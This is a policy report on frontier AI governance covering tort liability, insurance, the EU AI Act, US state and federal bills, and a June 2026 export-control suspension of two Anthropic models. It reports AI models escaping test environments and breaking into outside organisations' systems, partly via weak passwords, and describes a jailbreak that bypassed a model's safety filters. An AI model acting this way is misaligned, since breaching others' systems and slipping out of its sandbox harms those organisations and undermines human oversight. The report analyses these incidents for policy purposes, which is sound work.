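The result depends on courts treating the rule as a minimum. If obeying it were a complete defence, the developer would spend $30 million and no more. The regulator would then have to require $60 million, and would need to know that this was the right figure. Kolstad and colleagues also assume that the firm can't go bankrupt. Shavell drops that assumption and still finds that using both the rule and liability is usually best. The exception is when firms have so few assets, or face so little chance of a suit, that liability never makes them do more than the rule requires. In that case, the rule has to be as strict as it would be without liability.

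For frontier AI, this suggests that modest rules backed by liability may be enough for ordinary injuries, where a developer can pay and victims can sue. But for catastrophes, legislators can't count on liability to make up for a weak rule.

### The case for stronger AI liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks liability could deal with much of the catastrophic risk as well. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he argues that American law falls short because victims have to prove negligence and punitive damages are hard to get. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) proposes strict liability, punitive damages for near misses, and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities.

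Under strict liability, whoever causes an injury must pay for it, even if they were careful. Courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities, and Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. He points out that after a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. He expects courts to judge AI companies in the same narrow way, by asking whether they ran the standard tests and not whether they should have released a poorly understood model at all. Shavell's theory supports this concern, since it implies that a negligence rule gives firms too little reason to cut back on a risky activity, or to do safety research that no court would think of requiring.

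In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) adds that liability doesn't require legislators to agree on how dangerous AI is. A developer that thinks its model is safe can release it, but will pay if that belief turns out to be wrong.

Weil would use punitive damages in near-miss cases to account for the risk of catastrophe. In one example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury also finds that using the system created a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times the compensation. Weil acknowledges that American courts are reluctant to approve such multiples and normally require proof of malice or recklessness for punitive damages. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change both.

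The proposal requires juries to make a difficult estimate. If the jury in this example put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02 per cent, the punitive damages would total $200 million, and at 2 per cent they would total $20 billion. Few jurors, or experts, could say with confidence which estimate was right. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same kind of estimate, at least implicitly, before anyone has seen the system fail. This is a good answer to people who prefer regulation because it seems more exact. But a regulator can revise a rule that proves too strict, whereas an award ten times too large might bankrupt the company before it could be corrected.

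Other critics doubt that courts are suited to the job. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, to whom Weil was replying in 2024, see liability as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives, partly because case law develops slowly. Weil agrees that it does, and wants legislators to set the liability rules in advance. Kevin Frazier argues in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that judges and state officials lack technical expertise, and that dozens of different state laws would burden small companies most. Weil answers that strict liability is simple to apply because courts needn't decide what reasonable care would have been, and that it gives companies no separate compliance duties in each state. That is persuasive for compensation, but less so for punitive damages, where courts would still have to answer the hard technical question.

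Weil concedes several limits. Developers might move to countries with weaker laws. Governments that build AI themselves are usually immune from suit. If a company publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, and one of them then rushes out something dangerous, nobody could plausibly sue the first company. His scheme also works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If they turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring approval before release, as regulators do for medicines.

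### How lawsuits affect testing

A developer's own test results can become the best evidence against it. If a company releases a model despite a test report warning that it could break into hospital computers, a plaintiff harmed by such an attack can argue that the harm was foreseeable. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company not to run such a test, or not to write down a clear conclusion. It is hard to know how often this happens, because there is no record of tests that were never run.

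A duty of care, like the one in a current US Senate draft, instead encourages testing by making failure to test a legal risk. If other developers routinely check for a danger, a company that didn't will struggle to persuade a court that it was careful. But this mainly encourages tests that are already customary, rather than new ones that might reveal an unexpected problem.

Strict liability removes part of the problem, because the developer has to compensate victims whatever it knew. Weil's proposed punitive damages could bring the problem back. A jury estimating the chance of a catastrophe would naturally turn to the developer's own evaluations, so a company with alarming results on file might pay far more than one that never tested its model.

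Legislators have three main ways to protect candid testing: safe harbours, privilege and certified private auditors. A safe harbour gives legal protection to anyone who meets certain conditions. Bommasani and colleagues recommend one for outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a version in which testers would follow published rules, report flaws responsibly and not take or misuse sensitive data. In return, companies could neither sue them nor suspend their accounts for legitimate testing. Companies can also promise this by contract without waiting for a law. The main objection is that attackers could pose as researchers. Checking afterwards whether testers met the conditions would expose many impostors, but honest testers couldn't be certain of protection beforehand.

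A different kind of safe harbour protects developers. California's SB 813, as proposed, would have shielded them from liability claims if they complied with third-party standards. This rewards companies for adopting good practice but gives them little reason to do more, as with the developer in the earlier example, which stopped at $30 million.

Privilege would keep safety reports out of court altogether. Many American states protect hospitals' internal reviews of doctors' mistakes this way so that staff will speak frankly. The objection is that victims would lose evidence that is already hard to get. A narrower privilege could cover the reviewers' opinions while leaving the test data available to both sides.

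Certified private auditors would check developers' work under the supervision of a public or independent body. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests modeling that body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American companies' accounts. The main objection is that the auditors, like the assessors inside AI companies, might depend on the goodwill of the developers they check. Frazier adds that there are too few qualified auditors.

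Protecting outside testers has the strongest case, because it produces more information and takes nothing from victims. Shielding developers is harder to justify, and how much harder depends on the harm. In the $100 billion example, liability supplied only a fifth of the incentive the developer should have had, so legislators would lose relatively little by replacing it with a strict rule. They would lose a great deal by replacing it for ordinary injuries, where liability works well.

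### The law in December 2026

American courts have only begun to decide how existing law applies to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit against Character.AI and Google by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. Her claims included negligence and product liability. The ruling did not decide who was responsible, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. The case against OpenAI over another teenager's death raises similar questions. Both cases concern a company's own users, so neither will establish what a developer owes to people who don't use its model but are harmed by it.

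Even product liability, often called strict, can require something close to proof of negligence. *How Should AI Liability Work?* explains that since 1998 the leading guide for American judges has used a test that weighs the risks of a product's design against its usefulness. A plaintiff may therefore have to show that a safer design was available, which is difficult when the developer holds the evidence.

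SB 358, a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design, would close one gap. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. The original developer would have to pay if neither the user nor any firm that modified the model intended or could have foreseen the theft, provided that a human who did the same thing would be liable. The victims would not have to identify a precaution that the developer had missed.

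The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. If a company refuses to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, so safety rules also make the victim's case easier to prove.

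The directive has large gaps. It covers injury (including recognised psychological harm) and damage to property or data, but only individuals can claim, so the hospital in the report's opening example could not use it. It also does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may exclude some open-weight models. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims involving AI. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so those claims still depend on each country's own law.

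### What insurers will cover

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. A small group of insurers sells cover specifically for AI, while others are adding AI exclusions to ordinary liability policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Many older policies are "silent", meaning they neither include nor exclude AI, so companies may not know whether they have cover until they claim. The study relied on public documents, which don't show what insurers pay out.

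Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Some insurers have audited clients, funded safety research and refused to insure careless firms. Others have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged clients to hide information. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, because customers put little pressure on companies to prevent them.

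Trout therefore recommends requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer that they own together. An insurer owned by only one developer would not qualify, since the risk would stay with the same company. A shared insurer would give each developer a reason to watch the others, because all of them would pay for one member's accident. Trout's employer insures AI and has an interest in such proposals, but Trout prefers this narrower requirement to a general one to buy insurance.

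The size of the losses is harder to overcome. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers, and that much larger ones are nearly impossible to insure. It also predicts that insurers will struggle with criminal misuse, as they have with cyberattacks.

Governments could cover the rest, as the United States does for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to buy insurance but caps their liability, so the public bears losses above the cap. Weil opposes this model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI safe, so a cap would remove the developer's financial reason to prevent the worst accidents.

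## Laws that join the instruments

Most laws on frontier models now combine several instruments. They typically use compute to determine which developers they cover, and require those developers to assess their models and report some of the results to a public authority. A few also let the authority restrict a release.

A law that joins these instruments sets out which developers it covers, what they must do, how evidence reaches an authority, and how the authority can respond. If one of these parts is missing, the others can be nearly useless. An authority needs evidence to know when to use its powers, but if it has no power over releases, it can do little about an alarming report except ask the company to reconsider.

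The table compares four laws with two American proposals, the FRONTIER Act and an unpublished Senate draft.

| Law or proposal | What brings a developer under it | What the developer must do | What evidence reaches the authority | What the authority can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with heavier duties if it poses systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 FLOP) | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce systemic risks; document tests | Reports of serious incidents; documents and access to the model on request | Corrective measures; restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
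| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Incident reports within 15 days | Penalties of up to $1 million, but no halt to a release |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Being a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
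| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Being a large frontier developer | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The developer's disclosures, with an outside check on them | Enforcement by the attorney general; no approval needed for a release |
| FRONTIER Act (proposal) | Training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for bigger companies | Publish reports and a framework; undergo audits and outside assessment | Incident reports within 72 hours; assessments at least every six months | Temporary suspension of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
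| Senate draft (proposal) | Having a model with the most advanced capabilities | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Still under negotiation | A block on release, which the company could challenge in court |

### The EU's powers and the staff to use them

The EU's AI Act links the instruments more completely than any other law in force. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Amendments have postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The delay does not affect the rules for general-purpose models.

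Before release, developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to its guidance. The Commission's AI Office can then request documents, as its *Article 91* page explains. Under Article 92, the office can also evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access through a programming interface or to the source code.

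Article 93 connects these tests to the release decision. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These orders are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. It can also fine a company for refusing to hand over information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

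Because developers do not need permission to release a model, these powers help only if the Commission notices a danger and acts on it. A recall would work well for a hosted model but poorly for open weights that people have already downloaded. For an open model, an order would be fully effective only if the Commission made it before publication.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office also prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue" with the developer, and will turn to formal powers if the dialogue does not resolve its concerns. Dialogue takes few resources, and a developer may be franker in a meeting than in a legal dispute. But it produces no public decision, so outsiders can't tell whether the office has dealt with a problem or given up on it.

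Understaffing could be the EU AI Office's main weakness. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for its future enforcement work. The report recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Without enough staff to read source code, the office would gain little from its right to inspect it. Outside experts can help, but many of the people best qualified to judge frontier models work for the companies that build them.

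### Whether the AI Act reaches testing

The Commission may soon have to show how far its powers extend. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and Anthropic later disclosed three incidents of its own. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains that Irregular, a company helping Anthropic test its Claude model, had misconfigured the test, so Claude had real internet access when it should have been in a simulation. Claude got into the systems of three organisations, partly by exploiting weak passwords.

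In October the Commission consulted its panel of scientific experts and asked both companies for information. It received the companies' latest replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

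The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers argue that it does not apply to a model still under test. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but says they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official says this happened with Hugging Face.

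That reading would let the Commission act on the break-in, but it would make the Act's application depend partly on luck. If two companies ran the same careless test and only one model escaped, the Act would apply only to the company whose model escaped. In practice, the Act would work like liability, giving developers a reason to fear an accident without telling them how to prevent one. The Commission would also have no right to ask how a company isolates its models until something had gone wrong.

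People familiar with the case gave Bloomberg a broader argument that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 of the Act supports this argument because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from development as well as use. But the Act's duties fall on companies that put a model on the market, and a model under test may never be released. The Commission would therefore have a stronger case if the company later released the model, because it could then ask how the company had handled the risks of development.

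A court may have to choose between these readings. If it interprets the exemption broadly, the EU's most complete chain will not cover the stage at which both companies lost control of their models.

### What the American state laws leave out

California's SB 53 has a similar compute trigger, but it does not ban the release of a dangerous model. A company could write a weak safety framework, follow it exactly and release such a model without breaking this law.

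SB 53's incident reporting also has a gap, because the law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, in which a model reached another company's computers but hurt nobody, might not qualify on that ground. Reports go to the state's emergency services office, which is used to handling fires and earthquakes and would need outside help to judge whether a developer's account of its model made sense.

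New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline for reports from 15 days to 72 hours. The state has already opened registration for the developers the act will cover, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A shorter deadline helps if someone can act on the report quickly, for instance by warning other companies about a flaw that a model has exploited.

Illinois's SB 315 improves the evidence on whether large frontier developers follow their frameworks by requiring yearly independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. Without an audit, a state learns this mainly from the company itself, its employees or the press. However, the audits do not begin until 2028, which is a long time when companies release new models every few weeks.

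These laws are modest because stricter ones failed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the most demanding made little progress, while those that required what companies were already doing became law. Turning a voluntary promise into a legal duty still has some value, because a company under commercial pressure can no longer quietly drop the promise without risking a penalty.

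Utah's HB 286, a modest bill sponsored by a Republican, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. It died in the Senate after the White House told a state Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

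### China's registration duty and draft export restrictions

China's Announcement No. 48, from October 2026, could link release decisions to export control. Restrictions on exporting model weights are still in draft and not yet binding, but a registration duty is already in force.

Registration lets an authority know who is doing something, but does not by itself give it the power to refuse. Export restrictions could give it that power. They might also affect far more than sales to foreign customers, because a developer that posts weights on a public website can't stop people abroad from downloading them. If the final rules treat publication as an export, developers would in effect need an export licence to release an open model. The United States, by contrast, dropped its listed export control on weights in November.

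### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the strongest published American proposal, would add the links between instruments that the state laws lack. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. Its compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer couldn't avoid it by shifting compute from the first training run to later stages.

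The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to write the bill's detailed rules and oversee developers. A company's duties would increase with its size, measured over the previous three years.

| Developer | Size | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents |
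| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a framework; hire an auditor every year; register; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organisation to assess safety continuously |

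Counting spending as well as revenue is better than counting revenue alone, because a start-up can train a powerful model before it has many customers. But a company must meet both tests, so a laboratory that had raised billions and sold nothing would not need a safety framework or an audit, though it would still have to report incidents.

The yearly auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, while the licensed verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit and fail the assessment. The verifier must also send its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. This would give the government evidence, which the embedded assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic have no power to provide.

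The verifier's standard is harder to apply. The verifier must judge whether safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This requires valuing the benefits and estimating how often tests miss dangerous models, which nobody knows for a real model. Two competent verifiers could therefore disagree completely about the same evidence.

Verifiers' incentives could also affect their findings. The bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct. Their main risk is losing their licence, which the Under Secretary must revoke if a model they verified turns out to be inadequately safe. A verifier can avoid this by showing that it identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy, and was ignored. This gives it a reason to report problems, and perhaps to report too many. But a very large developer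 chooses its verifier, and may prefer one that finds few problems.

### When the government could stop a model

A verifier that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use, or impose narrower restrictions. Breaking the order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and a wilful violation could lead to prison.

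Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 0, and the developer asks for a hearing on day 10, the last day allowed. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days, by day 40. Because the provisional order expires by day 45, a decision on day 40 would leave at most five days to replace it with a final order. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the model can return, and the Secretary can issue a second provisional order only on materially different facts. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a fresh finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

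These limits help keep a temporary emergency power over companies from becoming permanent, but they offer less protection at the start. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, so a company could lose up to 45 days of sales to a mistake before a judge looked at it. Some delay in court review is reasonable if the danger is imminent, but it makes the Secretary's own hearing important, and there the Secretary would be judging a case that the Secretary had started.

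The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use informal pressure that might turn the review under Executive Order 14409 into a licensing requirement. They would have to give reasons and disclose their evidence. But the clause covers only actions based wholly or substantially on that risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as ordinary export policy, might still be able to use other powers.

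The FRONTIER Act covers testing more clearly than the EU's law does. Its emergency orders can apply to development and internal use, and developers must report a loss of control within 72 hours even if nobody is injured. An escape like the one in July would almost certainly qualify if the model was above the compute threshold.

The bill does very little about models below its threshold. The Under Secretary may raise the threshold but not lower it, and the emergency power applies only to models above it. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could therefore fall outside every part of the bill. The European Commission, by contrast, can extend EU rules to models below the EU's threshold.

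Open weights create a second gap. An emergency order would cover modified versions of a model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights would be free to keep using them.

The bill might also leave the new office short of money. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, from June, would have given the federal testing centre $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). They then split the draft into separate bills, and the FRONTIER Act's fees cover only its register of developers. Congress could therefore pass the duties without funding the work of judging the results.

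### The Senate draft

Senate negotiators have considered a more direct power, which would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Reuters report on the talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Under their bill, a company could appeal a block to a federal court. The bill would also create a duty of care requiring AI companies to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would override state AI laws.

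Joining these elements makes sense because a duty of care sets a standard, the power to block lets the government enforce it before anyone is hurt, and the court can correct a bad decision. In return, the industry would get preemption. But much depends on who produces the evidence. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts who verify and test the models, but the negotiators had not settled who would run the tests. If developers ran them alone, the government could block a dangerous model but might learn of the danger only from the company that wanted to release it.

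The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so nobody outside the talks could tell how high the standard would be or how much proof a block would require. Reports of a duty of care also leave unclear whether victims could sue for a breach or only the government could enforce the duty.

Democrats won both chambers in November, which will change who controls the talks. Thune and Cruz will lose their majority posts in January. Any bills Congress has not passed by then, including the FRONTIER Act, will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

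### The case for a single national rulebook

Preemption is the most disputed part of both proposals. Supporters say companies that operate nationwide need one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gives the example of laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do so. He also warns that states may define AI products differently, and that small firms might leave states where compliance becomes too difficult. Keith (2026) reports his remarks in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

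CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is almost no help in working out what anyone would save by displacing three laws on frontier safety.

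The cost argument is fairly weak for those laws, which mainly cover large companies and impose similar duties. A developer that must report within 15 days in one state and 72 hours in another can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. The laws conflict only when one state requires something that another forbids, or when different definitions force a company to run two separate systems.

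A better argument for national rules is that too few people know how to evaluate a frontier model for each of the fifty states to hire its own team. The federal government also has classified information about attackers, and a catastrophe would not be confined to one state. Even Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator behind HB 286, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

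Some frontier developers may welcome a national version of rules they already follow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines one developer's plan for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the main state frontier laws as federal law and then preempt the states. The plan would preserve the existing duties but prevent states from strengthening them later.

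### The case for letting states act

States have passed AI laws, while Congress has mostly debated them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft bill proposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop models. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed it.

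The FRONTIER Act then narrowed the freeze to three areas. It would block states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. They could probably also adopt stricter liability for AI developers, because liability is not one of the three areas. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan reported that these changes won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the earlier version.

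But the narrower freeze, unlike the one in June, has no expiry date. Its wording is also unclear, because "new" could mean obligations that a state adopts after the federal law, or any obligations beyond the federal ones. According to the sponsors' summary, the clause is aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which suggests the second meaning.

The bill could also leave a gap between state and federal duties. Its preemption clause contains no delay, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year before they needed a federal framework or audit. Verification would take longer, since the government could spend 180 days writing the rules, would then have to license a verifier, and could give developers another year to hire one. If California's law stopped applying immediately, some duties would disappear for a year before their replacements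 began. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, quoted by Capitol Releases, supports the bill but wants state laws to remain until the federal replacements are ready, which would remove the gap with little downside.

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, argues that neither a president nor a federal agency can erase a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) adds that Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law before any court had ruled on lawsuits against it. Federal pressure may therefore influence states even if the legal theory behind it is wrong.

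### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November 2026, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preempt only state laws less protective than the federal one, so states could set stricter rules. Lau and colleagues note that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosures about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The full text has not appeared.

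A federal minimum would address Carson's objection, since California could keep improving its law. It would also preserve state laws as a backup if federal enforcement weakened. However, companies would not get the single rulebook they want, because each state could add stronger rules.

Someone would also have to decide which laws are more protective. Suppose a state requires incident reports within 24 hours but no audits, while the federal law requires reports within 72 hours and a yearly audit. The state law would be overridden if the laws were compared as a whole, because it is weaker overall, but its stricter reporting deadline would survive if they were compared rule by rule. A state law that made developers publish their test methods would be harder to classify, because it would help outsiders check the tests but might also help companies cheat on them. Congress could avoid much of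 the litigation over these questions by stating that courts should compare individual duties and naming an official to make the first decision.

It is uncertain whether any of these bills will pass. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, too few to override a presidential veto without Republican votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that both parties are interested in frontier safety, but predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law unpredictable. Fiefia and Alan Butler, the head of EPIC, doubted in December that Congress would enact a comprehensive AI law within a year. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

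## When export law stopped a release: June 2026

No federal law expressly allows the US government to stop the release of a dangerous AI model, although the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft would both create that power. In June 2026, the Commerce Department instead used export law to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. It did so ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary review of new models.

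### Release, withdrawal and return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they shared one underlying model, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strict filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its trusted-access programme for cyber defence.

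Within three days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Officials then phoned Anthropic. According to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company said officials gave no details on the first call and only asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

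At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It barred foreign nationals in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model without a licence. The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

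Americans could in theory have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality at the moment of use. Checking location would not have been enough, because a Canadian visiting Chicago counted as foreign, but an American in Paris or a Canadian with permanent residence in the United States did not. Many people also use a model through another company's product, so the developer may not know who they are. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

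Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter about it, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5 was the easier of the two versions to misuse, but it had few users and Anthropic had already vetted them.

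The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Although no law required approval, Lutnick wrote in a post quoted in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

### How serious the bypass was

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave part of the administration's account. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports his claim that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort after Anthropic refused. Officials told FOX Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a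 workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. They also said they had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new executive order.

Anthropic disputed almost all of this. A source close to the company said Anthropic had never refused to fix anything and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Anthropic said the bypass had led Fable 5 to identify a few minor, already known flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

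The company then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws. Every model the company tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration.

This comparison is the best public evidence on either side, because it is specific enough for someone with the Amazon report to check. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result. The tests also show only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, which may be less than a determined attacker could have got with the same method.

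Anthropic says the technique would not have led to anything more valuable. Its filters are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. They block harmful and ambiguous requests, along with some that are probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin. Anthropic says the bypass reached only into this margin, which would mean that a safeguard failed but let nothing dangerous through. It distinguishes such minor cases from "universal" jailbreaks, which unlock a whole range of harmful behaviour, and says nobody had found one for Fable 5.

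The administration could still reasonably worry more about a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards than about one in a less capable model's, because getting past Fable 5's filters could expose Mythos 5's abilities. That might explain why it treated Fable 5 differently from GPT-5.5. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) notes that British government testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April, yet the June order was the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model. Officials did not publish this argument about Fable 5's abilities, or any technical evidence for their view of the bypass.

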